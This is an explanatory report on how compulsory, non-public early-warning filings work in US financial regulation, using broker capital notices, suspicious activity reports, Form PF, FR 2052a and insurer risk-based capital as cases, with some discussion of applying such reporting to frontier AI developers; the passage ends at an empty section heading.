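# Confidential early-warning reports to government: how compulsory non-public filings of risk indicators work, and their use for advanced AI

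## What a confidential early-warning report is

In a confidential early-warning report, a firm tells a government agency about a sign of trouble before the trouble does any harm. The law requires the firm to file the report, and the agency keeps it from the public. Stockbrokers in the United States file such reports when their capital runs low. Similar filings include banks' reports of suspicious transactions, hedge fund managers' returns on Form PF, and the reports that recent laws on advanced AI require from developers.

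The report is therefore compulsory, non-public, and about a risk rather than a completed harm. Each feature distinguishes it from another kind of reporting. If people may choose whether to file, the scheme is voluntary reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts eight programmes through which American pilots, dispatchers and air traffic controllers report problems to the Federal Aviation Administration in this way. If anyone may read the filing, it is public disclosure, and a firm in difficulty has to consider how its customers and lenders will react. If the duty starts only after a loss, the filing is an accident report, which can help prevent later accidents but not the one it describes.

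The line between risk and harm needs some care. Wei and Heim divide the road to an accident into stages. A hazard is a condition of the system itself, and a situation arises when the hazard meets the outside world. A near miss is an event that caused no harm but could readily have done so. Last comes the harm event. An early-warning report can concern anything short of that last stage. (Wei and Heim also class schemes as open, confidential or anonymous, but their concern there is who knows the reporter's identity. Here "confidential" refers to the contents. The agency knows perfectly well which broker is short of capital; the broker's customers do not.)

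Real schemes often fit these distinctions only in part. An American broker's annual report is not confidential by default. But according to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, the rule on annual reports allows a broker to bind its balance sheet separately and stamp every other page "confidential", which makes those pages confidential as far as the law permits. Similarly, a broker whose capital has dropped below the legal minimum has already broken a rule, so its notice reports a completed violation, although its customers may not have lost any money. Capital rules exist largely to protect customers, so it makes sense to count the notice as an early warning of harm to them.

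### The parts of a scheme

Every scheme of this kind has to settle the same eight matters. The table lists them and shows how SEC Rule 17a-11, the US rule for brokers, handles each one. The rule's current text appears in *SEA Rule 17a-11 and Related Interpretations* (2025), published by FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body.

| Part | What it is | In Rule 17a-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Filer | The firm that owes the report | Registered broker-dealers, with a few exceptions |
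| Risk indicator | A measured quantity or defined event that tends to precede harm | Mainly net capital; also debt relative to capital, out-of-date books, weak controls |
| Trigger | The threshold or event that makes a notice due | For net capital, a fall below 120 percent of the required minimum |
| Deadline | The time allowed after the trigger | 24 hours; the same day once capital is below the minimum itself |
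| Recipient agency | The public body to which the filing goes | The SEC, and the futures regulator for some firms; a copy goes to the self-regulatory body that examines the firm |
| Confidentiality protection | A legal rule on who may see the filing | None in the rule's own text |
| Use limit | A legal rule on what the filing may serve for, such as evidence against the filer | None in the rule's own text |
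| Action | What the agency can do next | Closer surveillance, demands for more data, limits on some borrowing |

A broker whose capital falls below its minimum must report both the capital it needs and the capital it has. This is in effect written evidence of its own violation, and no rule limits how that evidence can be used. Wei and Heim observe that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because people who fear a fine have a reason not to report. Their example is a voluntary system. In a compulsory system, silence is also an offence, but the fear remains.

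### Periodic filings and event notices

A filing is either a periodic report, due at fixed intervals whatever has happened, or an event notice, due within a set time after a triggering event.

Most schemes require both event notices and periodic filings, because each makes up for a weakness in the other. An event notice is fast, but it arrives only if the firm measures the indicator, sees that it has crossed the threshold and reports it. When no notice comes, the agency cannot tell whether the firm is healthy or hiding a problem. Healthy firms also submit periodic filings, which give the agency a baseline and a chance to detect when a firm should have sent an event notice but didn't. However, a problem that arises after one periodic filing may not appear until the next.

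American brokers file reports both on a fixed schedule and when certain events occur. FINRA's *Information Notice* (2025) covers their annual reports, their FOCUS reports (standard statements of a broker's finances and operations), a form on the custody of customers' assets, and several supplementary schedules. Under Rule 17a-11, a broker whose securities lending or repurchase business exceeds 25 times a measure of its capital must send a notice, unless it already reports that business every month. The SEC expects six brokers a year to report monthly instead.

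A firm can also file an event notice before the event if it controls whether the event happens. In its *Net Capital Rule* (1991), the SEC required brokers to give two business days' written notice before certain large withdrawals of capital for the benefit of owners and other related persons. The threshold was 30 percent of the firm's excess net capital within any 30 days.

### A worked example: the US broker-dealer rule

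Rule 17a-11 was a response to a paperwork crisis. Trading volume rose from about 3 million shares a day in 1960 to about 13 million in 1968, and back offices still processing trades by hand could not keep up. By December 1968, members of the New York Stock Exchange were late in delivering about $4 billion of securities. The exchanges closed one day a week so clerks could catch up. Then the market fell, and firms with little capital failed. The SEC's *Study of Unsafe and Unsound Practices of Brokers and Dealers* (1971) reports more than a dozen failures among the Exchange's member firms between 1967 and 1970, another 70 or more mergers and takeovers, and losses above $130 million.

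Brokers filed certified accounts with regulators once a year, and inspectors made spot checks. In the SEC's judgement, this had worked reasonably well until 1967. After that, some new firms ran up as much as half a million dollars of liabilities within a few months and then collapsed, too quickly for annual reports to give regulators much warning.

The SEC adopted Rule 17a-11 in July 1971. Under the current rule, a broker that must hold at least $250,000 of net capital has a warning level of $300,000, which is 120 percent of the minimum. Net capital is roughly what the broker would have left in liquid form after paying its debts, minus a deduction for the risk that the securities it holds lose value.

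On Monday the firm has $320,000 and does not have to notify anyone. On Tuesday it loses $30,000 and calculates that it has $290,000 left. It is still within the law and $40,000 above the minimum, but it now has 24 hours to notify the SEC and its designated examining authority, the self-regulatory body that inspects it. If another loss on Thursday takes it down to $240,000, it has broken the capital rule and must give notice the same day.

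Other triggers cover problems that this one would miss. A broker on the standard method of computing capital must also give notice when its debts exceed 12 times its net capital. A firm with a comfortable $400,000 in net capital must therefore give notice once its debts pass $4.8 million, even if it has lost no money. Brokers that use their own risk models must give notice when a model fails its backtest for the fourth time within 250 business days, because the model itself is then faulty. Given the record-keeping problems of the 1960s, it makes sense that a broker whose books are not up to date must also report this the same day and explain within 48 hours what it is doing about it.

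The 24-hour notice at 120 percent was a later addition to the rule. Under the 1971 version, a firm that fell below the warning level had to file a detailed form within 15 days of the end of the month, and keep filing monthly until it had stayed above the level for three months in a row. According to FINRA's *SEC Approves Major Revisions to Rule 17a-11* (1993), the SEC replaced those monthly forms with the 24-hour notice starting in August 1993. It reasoned that a prompt notice gave regulators enough warning, and that they could then ask for any other information they needed.

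The $50,000 margin mostly gives the regulator time, and how much depends on how quickly the firm loses money. A broker that loses $5,000 a day takes ten days to fall from the warning level to the minimum. But if a broker at $320,000 loses $80,000 in one afternoon, it passes both levels at once, and the regulator hears nothing until the broker is already in violation.

Regulators can use the time to watch the firm more closely and demand more data. For 30 days after giving notice, the firm may not take out a temporary subordinated loan, a short-term loan that ranks behind other creditors and that brokers use to support deals such as underwritings. The SEC did not want firms in difficulty to rely on such loans. FINRA's own rule, *4120. Regulatory Notification and Business Curtailment*, also ties capital warning levels to limits on a firm's business. According to CertFuel's *Regulatory Notification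 and Business Curtailment*, a study guide for industry exams and so not the best source, brokers that hold customers' assets or clear trades must notify FINRA at 150 percent of the minimum, which would be $375,000 here, and may not expand if the shortfall lasts more than 15 business days.

Setting every trigger at 150 or 200 percent would give earlier warning, but it would also bring in notices from more firms that were never going to fail, and staff would have to read them. The load is currently light. The SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission* (2023) puts the number of notices from brokers in 2022 at 86, excluding those on securities lending and on one type of swap account. Each takes a firm about an hour to prepare, and the SEC's existing staff review them as part of their regular duties.

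The notice is not normally public. The SEC (2023) states that it "will generally not publish or make available to any person" the notices it receives, because it regards them as material prepared for the use of regulators. The word "generally" allows for exceptions. Brokers' financial filings were not always confidential. In 1971 anyone could inspect their annual reports in the SEC's public files, and a survey for New York's attorney general urged brokers to send the details to their customers. The SEC doubted that customers would get much out of a technical form designed to reveal violations.

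### Three questions for the evidence

A rule like this can seem sensible and still fail, and the crisis that produced it shows three ways this can happen. Any evidence on early-warning reports has to address all three.

*Are the filings truthful?* Brokers calculate for themselves whether they have hit the 120 percent trigger, so a broker that miscalculates or doesn't do the calculation may fail to file. This can happen without dishonesty. In the late 1960s many firms had lost track of which securities they held and for whom, so they could not have filed an accurate report. The present rule provides a partial check by requiring exchanges and industry associations to alert the SEC when a member has not filed even after they have told it to. The SEC typically receives between six and eleven of these alerts a year. That is not a trivial number compared with 86 notices from the brokers themselves,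 and it excludes failures to file that nobody discovered.

A truthful filing may still fail to predict harm if it measures the wrong thing. During the crisis, brokers often could not find securities that their records said they should be holding. The SEC treated the value of the missing securities as a liability when it computed net capital, while the New York Stock Exchange counted only a modest reserve against them. The same firm could therefore look sound under the exchange's formula and short of capital under the SEC's. A trigger set at 120 percent of required capital gives little warning if capital is badly defined.

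An agency that receives warnings may be reluctant to act on them. By its own account, the SEC knew by early 1967 that something was wrong, and it later had some exchanges reporting to it almost daily on troubled firms. It had the authority to go to court to stop many of those firms from doing further business, but it was reluctant to do so, in part because the New York Stock Exchange wanted to handle liquidations itself with its own trust funds. Those funds were nearly exhausted by the time Congress created a scheme to protect customers. Earlier notices would have helped with the firms that nobody was watching, but they would not have made the SEC more willing to act against the firms it was already watching.

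Advanced AI raises the same questions because a few companies hold so much of the relevant information. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) discusses AI R&D automation, the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces new AI systems. It points out that much of the data on this automation will exist only within the companies doing it, because they use their systems internally first, and that a good deal could change before anyone outside noticed. The compulsory reporting frameworks it reviews either do not adequately cover this internal use or do not specify which indicators a company must report. Senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models), are among the co-authors, so the call for more reporting comes partly from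 inside the industry.

Some developers publish figures voluntarily. Anthropic, for instance, reports that the share of its R&D work that AI systems complete with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Chan and colleagues find such voluntary tracking incomplete and uneven, and want governments to consider requiring standardised reports. An agency that received the 26 percent figure in confidence would be in a harder position than the SEC with its $290,000 broker. It would know that the number had risen fast, but it would have no legal minimum to compare it with and no half-century of failed firms from which to judge how close to trouble 26 percent is.

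## What financial regulators collect, and how

The SEC decided in advance which number matters and how low is too low, so a regulator can tell immediately what a broker's capital notice means. Other financial regulators set their criteria differently, and some leave the judgment to the firm. Four American schemes show much of this variation. Banks report transactions that their own staff find suspicious. Hedge fund managers report a loss once it passes a fixed percentage. The largest banks send the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, details of their cash flows every business day, and the Fed must identify any signs of trouble itself. Insurers calculate a capital ratio once a year, and that ratio determines what their supervisor must do.

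### Suspicious activity reports

A US bank must report a transaction of $5,000 or more if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, that the customer is trying to evade reporting rules, or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose and does not fit the customer's usual business (31 CFR 1020.320). The bank has 30 calendar days to file the report after first detecting the facts. If it has no suspect, it may take another 30 days to identify one. It must also telephone the authorities immediately about urgent matters, such as ongoing money laundering.

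Suppose a bakery that normally deposits $2,000 in cash each week starts depositing $9,500 every other day. Banks must automatically report cash transactions above $10,000, so the bakery may be trying to stay under that level, which is a crime in itself, or it may have won a catering contract. A dollar threshold can't distinguish between these cases, so someone at the bank has to look at the account, perhaps ask the customer a question, and decide whether the explanation is good enough. If it isn't, the bank files a report whose most important part is a free-text narrative of what happened and why it looks wrong. The bank is not allowed to tell the bakery about the report. The report goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, which keeps a central database that investigators and regulators can search.

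Whether to file is therefore a matter of judgement, and two careful banks could judge the same bakery differently. One advantage is that criminals have no fixed threshold to stay safely below. However, an examiner checking whether a bank should have filed has to repeat the bank's reasoning.

Banks and other firms with the same duty filed about 4.6 million reports in fiscal year 2023, according to FinCEN's review. That is more than 12,000 a day, compared with the brokers' 86 notices in a year. In October 2025, FinCEN and the federal bank supervisors issued guidance to reduce the work. It explains that deposits near $10,000 do not by themselves require a report, and that a bank does not have to document a decision not to file, which saves time but leaves examiners with less to check.

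Suspicious activity reports don't fit the idea of an early warning well. If a bakery deposits cash from a crime, that crime may have ended long ago, and the report is then a warning about what the customer will do next.

### Form PF: periodic returns and 72-hour notices

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress told the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, to collect data on private funds. These are hedge funds, private equity funds and similar funds that do not sell to the general public. The two agencies adopted Form PF for this purpose in 2011. SEC-registered investment advisers must file it if they manage at least $150 million in private funds. The CFTC and SEC's *Form PF; Reporting Requirements for All Filers* (2026) counts 3,999 such advisers in early 2025, with 54,039 funds and about $25.5 trillion in gross assets.

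Every filer gives general information, such as each fund's size, borrowing and types of investor. Advisers managing at least $1.5 billion in hedge fund assets file quarterly rather than annually and give far more detail on each "qualifying" fund, one with net assets of $500 million or more. Only 617 advisers manage qualifying funds, but these funds hold about 85 percent of the hedge fund assets reported on the form.

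The SEC (2023) added event notices for the larger hedge funds mainly because a quarterly return can be badly out of date in a crisis. The triggers include extraordinary losses, sharp increases in margin (the collateral that lenders demand), defaults, the loss of a prime broker (the bank or securities firm that lends to the fund and handles its trades), serious disruption of operations, and trouble paying withdrawing investors. Private equity advisers also have to report certain events, such as investors removing a fund's manager, but have until 60 days after the quarter ends.

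Under the loss trigger, an adviser must file if a fund loses 20 percent or more of its value over any ten business days. A $1 billion fund would reach that threshold by losing $20 million a day for ten business days, or $200 million in one day.

The SEC first proposed to calculate the 20 percent threshold from the fund's most recent net asset value, which could be out of date. Suppose that figure was $1 billion, and the fund has since grown to $1.5 billion and then loses $220 million. The fund would have had to notify the SEC, because the loss is 22 percent of the old figure, even though it is less than 15 percent of the fund's actual size. A fund that had shrunk might not have had to report a serious loss. The final rule therefore uses a running estimate of the fund's value.

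The running estimate can be out of date, because if a position has no daily price, the adviser may carry the last price forward without putting it through fair-valuation procedures. This saves advisers a lot of work, but a fund full of hard-to-sell loans could lose a fifth of its real value while the estimate barely changes.

An adviser has to file as soon as practicable, and at most 72 hours after the event or after it reasonably believes the event has happened. The SEC had wanted notices within one business day, but advisers objected that they would have to rush out inaccurate reports during a crisis. The notice is mostly figures and tick boxes, with optional space for explanation, because the SEC did not want advisers writing prose under pressure. It also expected the boxes to help its staff screen out false alarms. A suspicious activity report, by contrast, relies mainly on its narrative.

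Several industry groups doubted that these events reveal much about the financial system. They argued that hedge fund investors accept the risk of losses, and that in a falling market the SEC would receive many notices of limited value. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for financial regulation, answered that a 20 percent loss in ten days would be significant for any hedge fund and could make some insolvent. The SEC thought the notices would be most useful when many arrived at once, because staff could see which funds held similar positions and contact them or their lenders. I think the disagreement is partly about numbers, because one such loss is weak evidence of wider trouble but thirty in an afternoon are strong evidence, provided someone has time to read the notices.

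Some advisers also complained that the notices would help the SEC's examiners and enforcement lawyers as much as anyone watching for a financial crisis. The SEC did not really deny this, and its release lists informal contact, examinations and investigations among the possible responses to a notice. An adviser that files a notice may therefore prompt an investigation, while the SEC has no duty to act on the risk.

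### What is in force on Form PF in late 2026

Only one of the two recent sets of amendments to Form PF is in operation. The 72-hour notices come from that set, adopted in 2023, and have applied since 11 December 2023. In April, the law firm Alston & Bird reminded advisers in *SEC/CFTC Propose Amendments to Reduce Form PF Reporting Burdens* (2026) that they must keep filing these notices.

The 2024 amendments to Form PF expanded the periodic returns, but advisers have never had to comply with them. The agencies moved the compliance date from 12 March 2025 to June 2025, then to October 2025, and then to October 2026. On 31 August 2026, the CFTC and SEC's *Form PF; Reporting Requirements for All Filers and Large Hedge Fund Advisers* (2026) moved it again, to 1 July 2027. Until then, advisers may use the older form.

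Caroline Crenshaw, then an SEC commissioner, objected to the third postponement. FindKnowDo's *CFTC and SEC Extend Form PF Compliance Deadline* quotes her as saying that the agency was delaying the amendments "indefinitely" in order to undo them. The CFTC and SEC's April 2026 proposal to cut the form back gives her some support. The two agencies say the latest delay will spare advisers the cost of meeting requirements that may soon disappear. They also accept that regulators will not have the new data if a significant market event occurs in the meantime.

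The April proposal would raise the general filing threshold from $150 million to $1 billion. This would cut the number of filers from 3,999 to about 2,280, but the form would still cover 94 percent of registered advisers' private fund assets, down from 96 percent. That is a good tradeoff if the aim is to measure the industry. SEC commissioner Hester Peirce (2026) notes that the thresholds have not changed since 2011, although private fund assets have more than tripled since 2013.

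The change for hedge funds matters more for early warning. The threshold for a large hedge fund adviser would rise from $1.5 billion to $10 billion, removing almost two-thirds of the advisers now in that group. Those advisers would no longer file quarterly and, as the law firm Willkie notes, would generally no longer have to file 72-hour notices. The CFTC and SEC say quarterly filings would still cover more than 80 percent of hedge fund assets.

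However, the share of assets covered is the wrong measure for early-warning reports. In 2023 the SEC argued that a fund's large loss could signal market stress even if the fund was not among the largest or most indebted. If that is right, smaller advisers' notices are more valuable than their share of assets suggests. The 2026 proposal predicts little practical effect on the monitoring of systemic risk, based mainly on the share of assets that would still be covered.

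The proposal would also remove the requirements to report that a fund has defaulted on a margin call or cannot pay departing investors. The SEC argues that a serious margin default will probably show up anyway as a 20 percent loss or a sharp margin increase, and that advisers struggle to tell when a fund has become "unable" to meet a call. The overlap is probably large but incomplete, because a fund can run out of cash after a fairly modest loss if its other assets are hard to sell.

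Advisers would also have the full 72 hours to file and would no longer have to file sooner if they can. The agencies ask whether to abolish the 72-hour notices entirely. The comment period closed on 23 June 2026. At the end of August the agencies were still considering the replies, so the 2023 triggers remain in force for now.

### FR 2052a: daily data without an alarm

Banking groups file Form FR 2052a, the Complex Institution Liquidity Monitoring Report, on a fixed schedule rather than in response to a trigger. Under the Federal Reserve's instructions, the largest and most complex groups report every business day, with a lag of two business days, and smaller groups within the scheme report monthly. They report the cash they expect to receive and pay out, broken down by product, counterparty type, currency and due date. They also list the assets they could sell or pledge to raise cash.

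All this detail lets supervisors see problems that a single ratio doesn't show. Suppose two banks each expect to pay out $50 billion over the next 30 days and hold $55 billion in assets they can quickly turn into cash. Both have a ratio of 110 percent. But if one of them owes $40 billion of the $50 billion this week, mostly to a few large corporate depositors, it is in a much weaker position. The Fed can see this in the daily data even if it didn't predict that corporate depositors would be the problem.

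It is the Fed's job, rather than the bank's, to decide whether anything is wrong, and there is no threshold that the bank can stay just above to avoid attention. A supervisor who receives thousands of lines from a bank each day needs software, staff and some idea of what is normal. If nobody runs the right comparison, the Fed will miss the problem even when the bank files accurate data on time.

The Fed supplements this detailed daily report with an alert like the one that applies to brokers. A separate rule, the liquidity coverage ratio, requires large banks to hold enough liquid assets to get through 30 days of stress. A bank must notify the Fed on any business day when its ratio falls below the minimum. If a bank that calculates the ratio daily stays below the minimum for three business days in a row, it must also submit a recovery plan.

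### Insurers' risk-based capital

In the three schemes so far, the agency chooses its response, but state insurance law removes some of that choice. By 1 March each year, each insurer files a risk-based capital report for the previous year with the insurance commissioner of its home state. A formula uses the risks in the insurer's investments and policies to calculate a benchmark called the authorised control level. The insurer then divides its actual capital by that benchmark.

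The rules come from the Risk-Based Capital for Insurers Model Act, a template that the national association of state insurance commissioners wrote and states have enacted into law. For example, an insurer might start with $160 million of capital against a benchmark of $50 million, then have several bad years. At its initial ratio of 320 percent, it can carry on as before.

| Capital | Ratio | Band | What follows |
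|---|---|---|---|
| $90 million | 180% | Company action (150 to 200%) | The insurer must submit a recovery plan within 45 days |
| $65 million | 130% | Regulatory action (100 to 150%) | The commissioner must also examine the insurer and order corrections |
| $45 million | 90% | Authorised control (70 to 100%) | The commissioner may take control of the insurer |
| $30 million | 60% | Mandatory control (below 70%) | The commissioner must take control, with up to 90 days' grace if recovery looks likely |

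(An insurer between 200 and 300 percent can also land in the first band if a separate test shows that its position is deteriorating.)

At 90 percent, this insurer still has $45 million more than it owes. In an ordinary bankruptcy, its creditors might have to wait until that money was gone. The commissioner can step in while there is still money to pay policyholders, without first persuading a court that the insurer is close to failing. At 60 percent, the commissioner has little choice but to step in, which directly addresses the kind of reluctance the SEC showed in the late 1960s.

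The bands depend on a ratio that the insurer calculates itself and reports once a year. If an insurer's capital collapses in January, the collapse may not show up in the ratio until the report due in March of the following year, fourteen months later. Commissioners also have quarterly accounts and examinations, but these do not change the ratio. Insurers know in advance what consequences a given ratio will have, so a company whose ratio is about to fall from 201 percent to 199 has a strong reason to look for another favourable assumption before it files.

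### How filings reach other agencies

Each of these filings goes first to a single agency, but financial trouble spreads between firms that different agencies oversee. A hedge fund under the SEC may owe money to a bank under the Fed and hold the same bonds as an insurer under a state commissioner. In 2010, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council and the Office of Financial Research to monitor the whole system. The Office supplies the Council with data and analysis.

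Ten of the Council's 15 members vote, including the Treasury Secretary, who chairs it, and the heads of the Fed, the SEC and the CFTC. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025), the Council is not a regulator. If it finds a threat, it normally recommends that a member agency act. It has used its formal power to make such recommendations once in 15 years, on money market funds in 2012.

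The Council can also place a large non-bank firm under Fed supervision if two-thirds of its voting members, including the Treasury Secretary, agree. It has done this to four firms, and by 2018 it had released all of them.

Form PF is the clearest case of a filing designed with the Council in mind, since the law behind it names assessing systemic risk as a purpose. Suppose several funds with the same trade report 20 percent losses on one day. The SEC receives the notices, and the Office of Financial Research can compare the funds' positions with what it knows about their borrowing. The Council brings in people who know about the lenders, and it can discuss whether the banks that lent to the funds are in danger. But if the remedy is a new rule for hedge fund advisers, the Council has to recommend it to the SEC, which already had the notices.

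The Office has also collected daily data itself since 2019 on part of the repo market, where firms borrow cash overnight or for short periods against securities. The Office of Financial Research's *Data Collections* describes a further gap in the data on loans that dealers arrange directly with their clients, without a clearing house. The Office estimated that $2 trillion of these loans were outstanding each day. In its voluntary 2022 pilot, nine dealers reported three days of trades, and in May 2024 it issued a rule requiring daily reports. Hedge funds borrow in this market, so the data could help a regulator work out who stands to lose when a fund files a notice.

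The Office processes the data in a computer system called the OFR Analytical Environment, which the Department of the Treasury's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Impact Assessment* (2026) describes. Software first scans incoming files for malware in an isolated area and checks that they are intact. A small group of staff then converts them into usable datasets and stores them. Researchers work on copies in a separate workspace and keep them there only while a project lasts. Access depends on a person's role, and employees lose it when they leave.

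The Treasury approved an earlier privacy assessment of the system in 2016, and the June 2026 version is a periodic review that also covers several new data sources. The 2026 version lists the contact details of people who submit Form PF among the system's holdings, so at least some Form PF data reach the Office. Because it is a privacy assessment, it does not cover how quickly the data arrive or what researchers do with them.

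The Office had 162 full-time-equivalent staff and a budget of $119 million in fiscal year 2024, compared with 36 staff and $11 million for the Council. The Congressional Research Service reports that current plans would leave the Office with fewer employees in fiscal year 2026 than at any time since its start-up years. It has had no permanent director since 2022. The U.S. Code funds it through a charge on the largest bank holding companies and any non-bank firms that the Fed supervises, so it does not depend on Congress for an annual budget. But its size has still risen and fallen with successive Treasury Secretaries. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a provision against the Office, but the final law omitted that provision.

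Any scheme that sends an agency large amounts of raw data needs an agency that can keep analysts, computers and institutional memory in place for years. Daily cash flows and repo trades are useful only if the agency can do this, whereas one competent person can follow up a broker's capital notice by telephone.

### The four schemes compared

| | Suspicious activity reports | Form PF | FR 2052a | Risk-based capital |
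|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filer | Banks; other financial firms under similar rules | Advisers with $150 million or more in private funds | Large banking groups | Insurers |
| Content | Transaction details and a narrative | Fund data; figures and tick boxes in notices | Cash flows and liquid assets in detail | Capital and a formula for risk |
| Trigger | Suspicion, from $5,000 | For notices, events such as a 20% loss in ten business days | None | None for the report; ratio bands for what follows |
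| Deadline | 30 days, or 60 without a suspect | 72 hours for hedge fund notices; returns quarterly or annually | Two business days for daily filers | 1 March each year |
| Recipient | FinCEN | SEC, with access for the Council | Federal Reserve | State insurance commissioner |
| Route to action | Investigators search the database and may open a case | SEC may make contact, examine or investigate; Council may recommend | Supervisors analyse the data and may press the bank | The band sets the minimum response |

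All of this describes what the law requires. Legal texts do not show whether the bank reported the bakery's deposits or whether anyone at FinCEN opened the report, and a requirement can seem sensible for years while producing nothing useful.

Since 2011, for example, Form PF has required advisers to larger hedge funds to report how much of the collateral received from trading partners the funds may reuse, and how much they have reused. Regulators ask because reused collateral ties firms together and can spread a failure from one to the next. But the contracts typically do not state what percentage of the collateral the fund may reuse. A contract may instead set the limit as a percentage of what the fund owes the partner, for instance. Advisers therefore typically entered a rough estimate such as 0 or 100 percent. The CFTC and SEC now describe the answers as unreliable and propose to delete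 the question.

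## How filings are kept secret, and when secrecy has failed

A hedge fund adviser that must report a 20 percent loss will care who reads the notice. If the fund's lenders saw it, they might demand more collateral or refuse to renew their loans, and the notice could help cause the collapse regulators wanted to prevent. The adviser may worry just as much about the SEC, which can respond by opening an investigation.

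The law deals with these two worries separately. US financial law has many confidentiality protections, each meant to stop a different reader from seeing a filing. It has far fewer limits on how filings may be used, which would address the second worry.

### Requests from the public

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone may ask a US federal agency for its records, and the agency must hand them over unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and "confidential" commercial or financial information.

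Lawyers argued for decades about the word "confidential". In 1974 a federal appeals court in Washington held that information was confidential if its release would probably cause the firm substantial competitive harm, or would make it harder for the government to obtain such information in the future. A journalist could therefore argue that the harm would be small. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture how much individual grocery stores took in food stamps, and two lower courts sided with the paper.

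In June 2019 the Supreme Court reversed the lower courts. The Justice Department's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) summarises the new test, under which information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Six justices joined the opinion. It set aside a long-standing precedent, as SCOTUSblog's *Court gives broad meaning to "confidential" in FOIA exemption* points out.

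A firm now has to show how it treats the information, which is easier than predicting how a competitor would use it. A broker that has told nobody about its low capital should have little trouble showing that it keeps the figure private, but a company that has already put the same figure on its website has no claim. The words "at least" leave open whether the government must also have promised privacy, so a cautious agency can print that promise on the form.

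Exemption 8 of the Freedom of Information Act covers examination, operating and condition reports that an agency supervising financial institutions writes or uses, and anything related to them. A firm does not have to show that it kept the contents private for the exemption to apply. In 1980 an appeals court applied the exemption even to reports on a bank that had already closed. The SEC uses similar wording when it describes brokers' capital notices as material for the use of regulators.

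Congress has also written protections for particular filings, including suspicious activity reports and Form PF. These protections are the most secure because nobody has to argue about whether a filing fits a general category. An AI developer's filing would not normally qualify for Exemption 8, so it would depend on Exemption 4 or on a specific exemption, such as the one in California's AI statute.

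### Bans on officials and on filers

FOIA exemptions allow an agency to withhold a record but do not require it to. The requirement comes from other laws, such as the Trade Secrets Act. Under that act, a federal employee who discloses a firm's confidential business information without legal authority can go to prison for up to a year and must be fired.

Suspicious activity reports have stricter rules, which also bind the filer. Neither the bank nor officials may tell the customer about a report, and a deliberate violation can bring up to five years in prison. If the bakery owner from the earlier example learned of the report, they could move the money or destroy records. The ban covers the report and anything that would reveal its existence. It does not cover the underlying facts, so the bakery can still get its own bank statements, and a court can order the bank to produce them.

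The bakery may also be innocent, lose its account and want to sue, so the law gives the bank a safe harbour against customers' claims over what it reported. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether the bank must have had a good-faith suspicion to qualify. One in Atlanta has held that it must, while courts in New York and Boston have found no such condition in the statute. Protecting banks without that condition encourages them to report when in doubt, but it also leaves a customer without a remedy if an employee files a report out of spite.

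Bank supervisors treat their examination reports, including the ratings, as agency property. A bank may not publish its rating, even an excellent one. If strong banks could advertise their ratings, depositors would suspect any bank that did not. Form PF has no comparable ban, so an adviser may tell its investors about a loss.

### Other agencies, Congress and foreign governments

Bans on public disclosure do not stop government agencies from sharing filings with each other, and some laws encourage it. For example, the Financial Stability Oversight Council can require reports from bank holding companies with at least $250 billion in assets. But the law, as reproduced in PolicyRisk's *§5326 Reports*, directs the Council to rely as far as possible on reports those companies already give other regulators, and to keep them confidential. This spares a bank from filing twice, but it also means a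 second agency holds a copy.

Congress has a stronger claim to see these filings than the public does. FOIA's exemptions give agencies no authority to withhold information from Congress, and the Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in debate. An agency can ask a committee to keep a filing private, but it can do little if a member reads it aloud in the chamber.

Agencies usually need an agreement to share information abroad. US banking agencies may give information to foreign supervisors that agree to keep it confidential. FinCEN exchanges financial intelligence with its foreign counterparts through the Egmont Group, an international network of financial intelligence units. In both cases, the filer has to trust a foreign agency to keep its information secret.

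### Who may read one Form PF notice

Suppose a $1 billion hedge fund loses $220 million in a week and its adviser files a notice. The Investment Advisers Act, as Congress amended it in 2010, sets out who may read that notice.

| Reader | Reason for access | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| SEC staff | Monitoring, examinations, investigations | Nobody can compel the SEC to release the notice to the public |
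| FINRA | Runs the electronic filing system for the SEC | Must protect the notice as the SEC does |
| Oversight Council and Office of Financial Research | Assessing systemic risk | The same, and FOIA does not apply to the Council's copy |
| Other federal agencies and self-regulatory bodies | A request within their own jurisdiction | Must protect the notice as the SEC does |
| Congress | Oversight | An agreement of confidentiality |
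| A federal court | An order in a case brought by the United States or the SEC | The judge decides what to seal |

The fund's lenders, its competitors and foreign regulators are not on the list. Still, several organisations may have a copy by the following month, and the adviser may not know which.

The June 2026 privacy assessment from the Department of the Treasury gives some details of one of these copies, held by the Office of Financial Research. It includes the full names of fund principals, partners and officers from Form PF, along with their industry registration numbers. The Office gives datasets with personal details a "moderate" security rating, the middle of three federal levels. The assessment also states generally that the Office discloses information from the system as far as FOIA requires. However, the system holds everything from flood insurance records to news articles, and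 the specific protection in the Advisers Act should keep Form PF filings out of any such release.

The notice is secret, but nothing in the table stops the SEC from using it against the adviser who filed it. Under the last row, the SEC can use it as evidence in its own case.

Other financial filings can also protect a bank against outsiders but not against the government. The safe harbour for suspicious activity reports protects a bank from lawsuits by its customers, but not from a penalty if the report shows that the bank ignored the problem for a year. A bank that gives an examiner a memo from its lawyers keeps its legal privilege against everyone except the examiner's agency.

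If regulators could never use what a firm reported, a firm could put evidence of its own misconduct out of their reach by reporting it. But a firm that expects punishment has a reason to interpret the reporting trigger narrowly. One compromise is to stop regulators from relying on the report alone but let them prove the same facts with other evidence. US law on cyber-incident reports takes roughly this approach.

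### The EDGAR intrusion and the FinCEN Files

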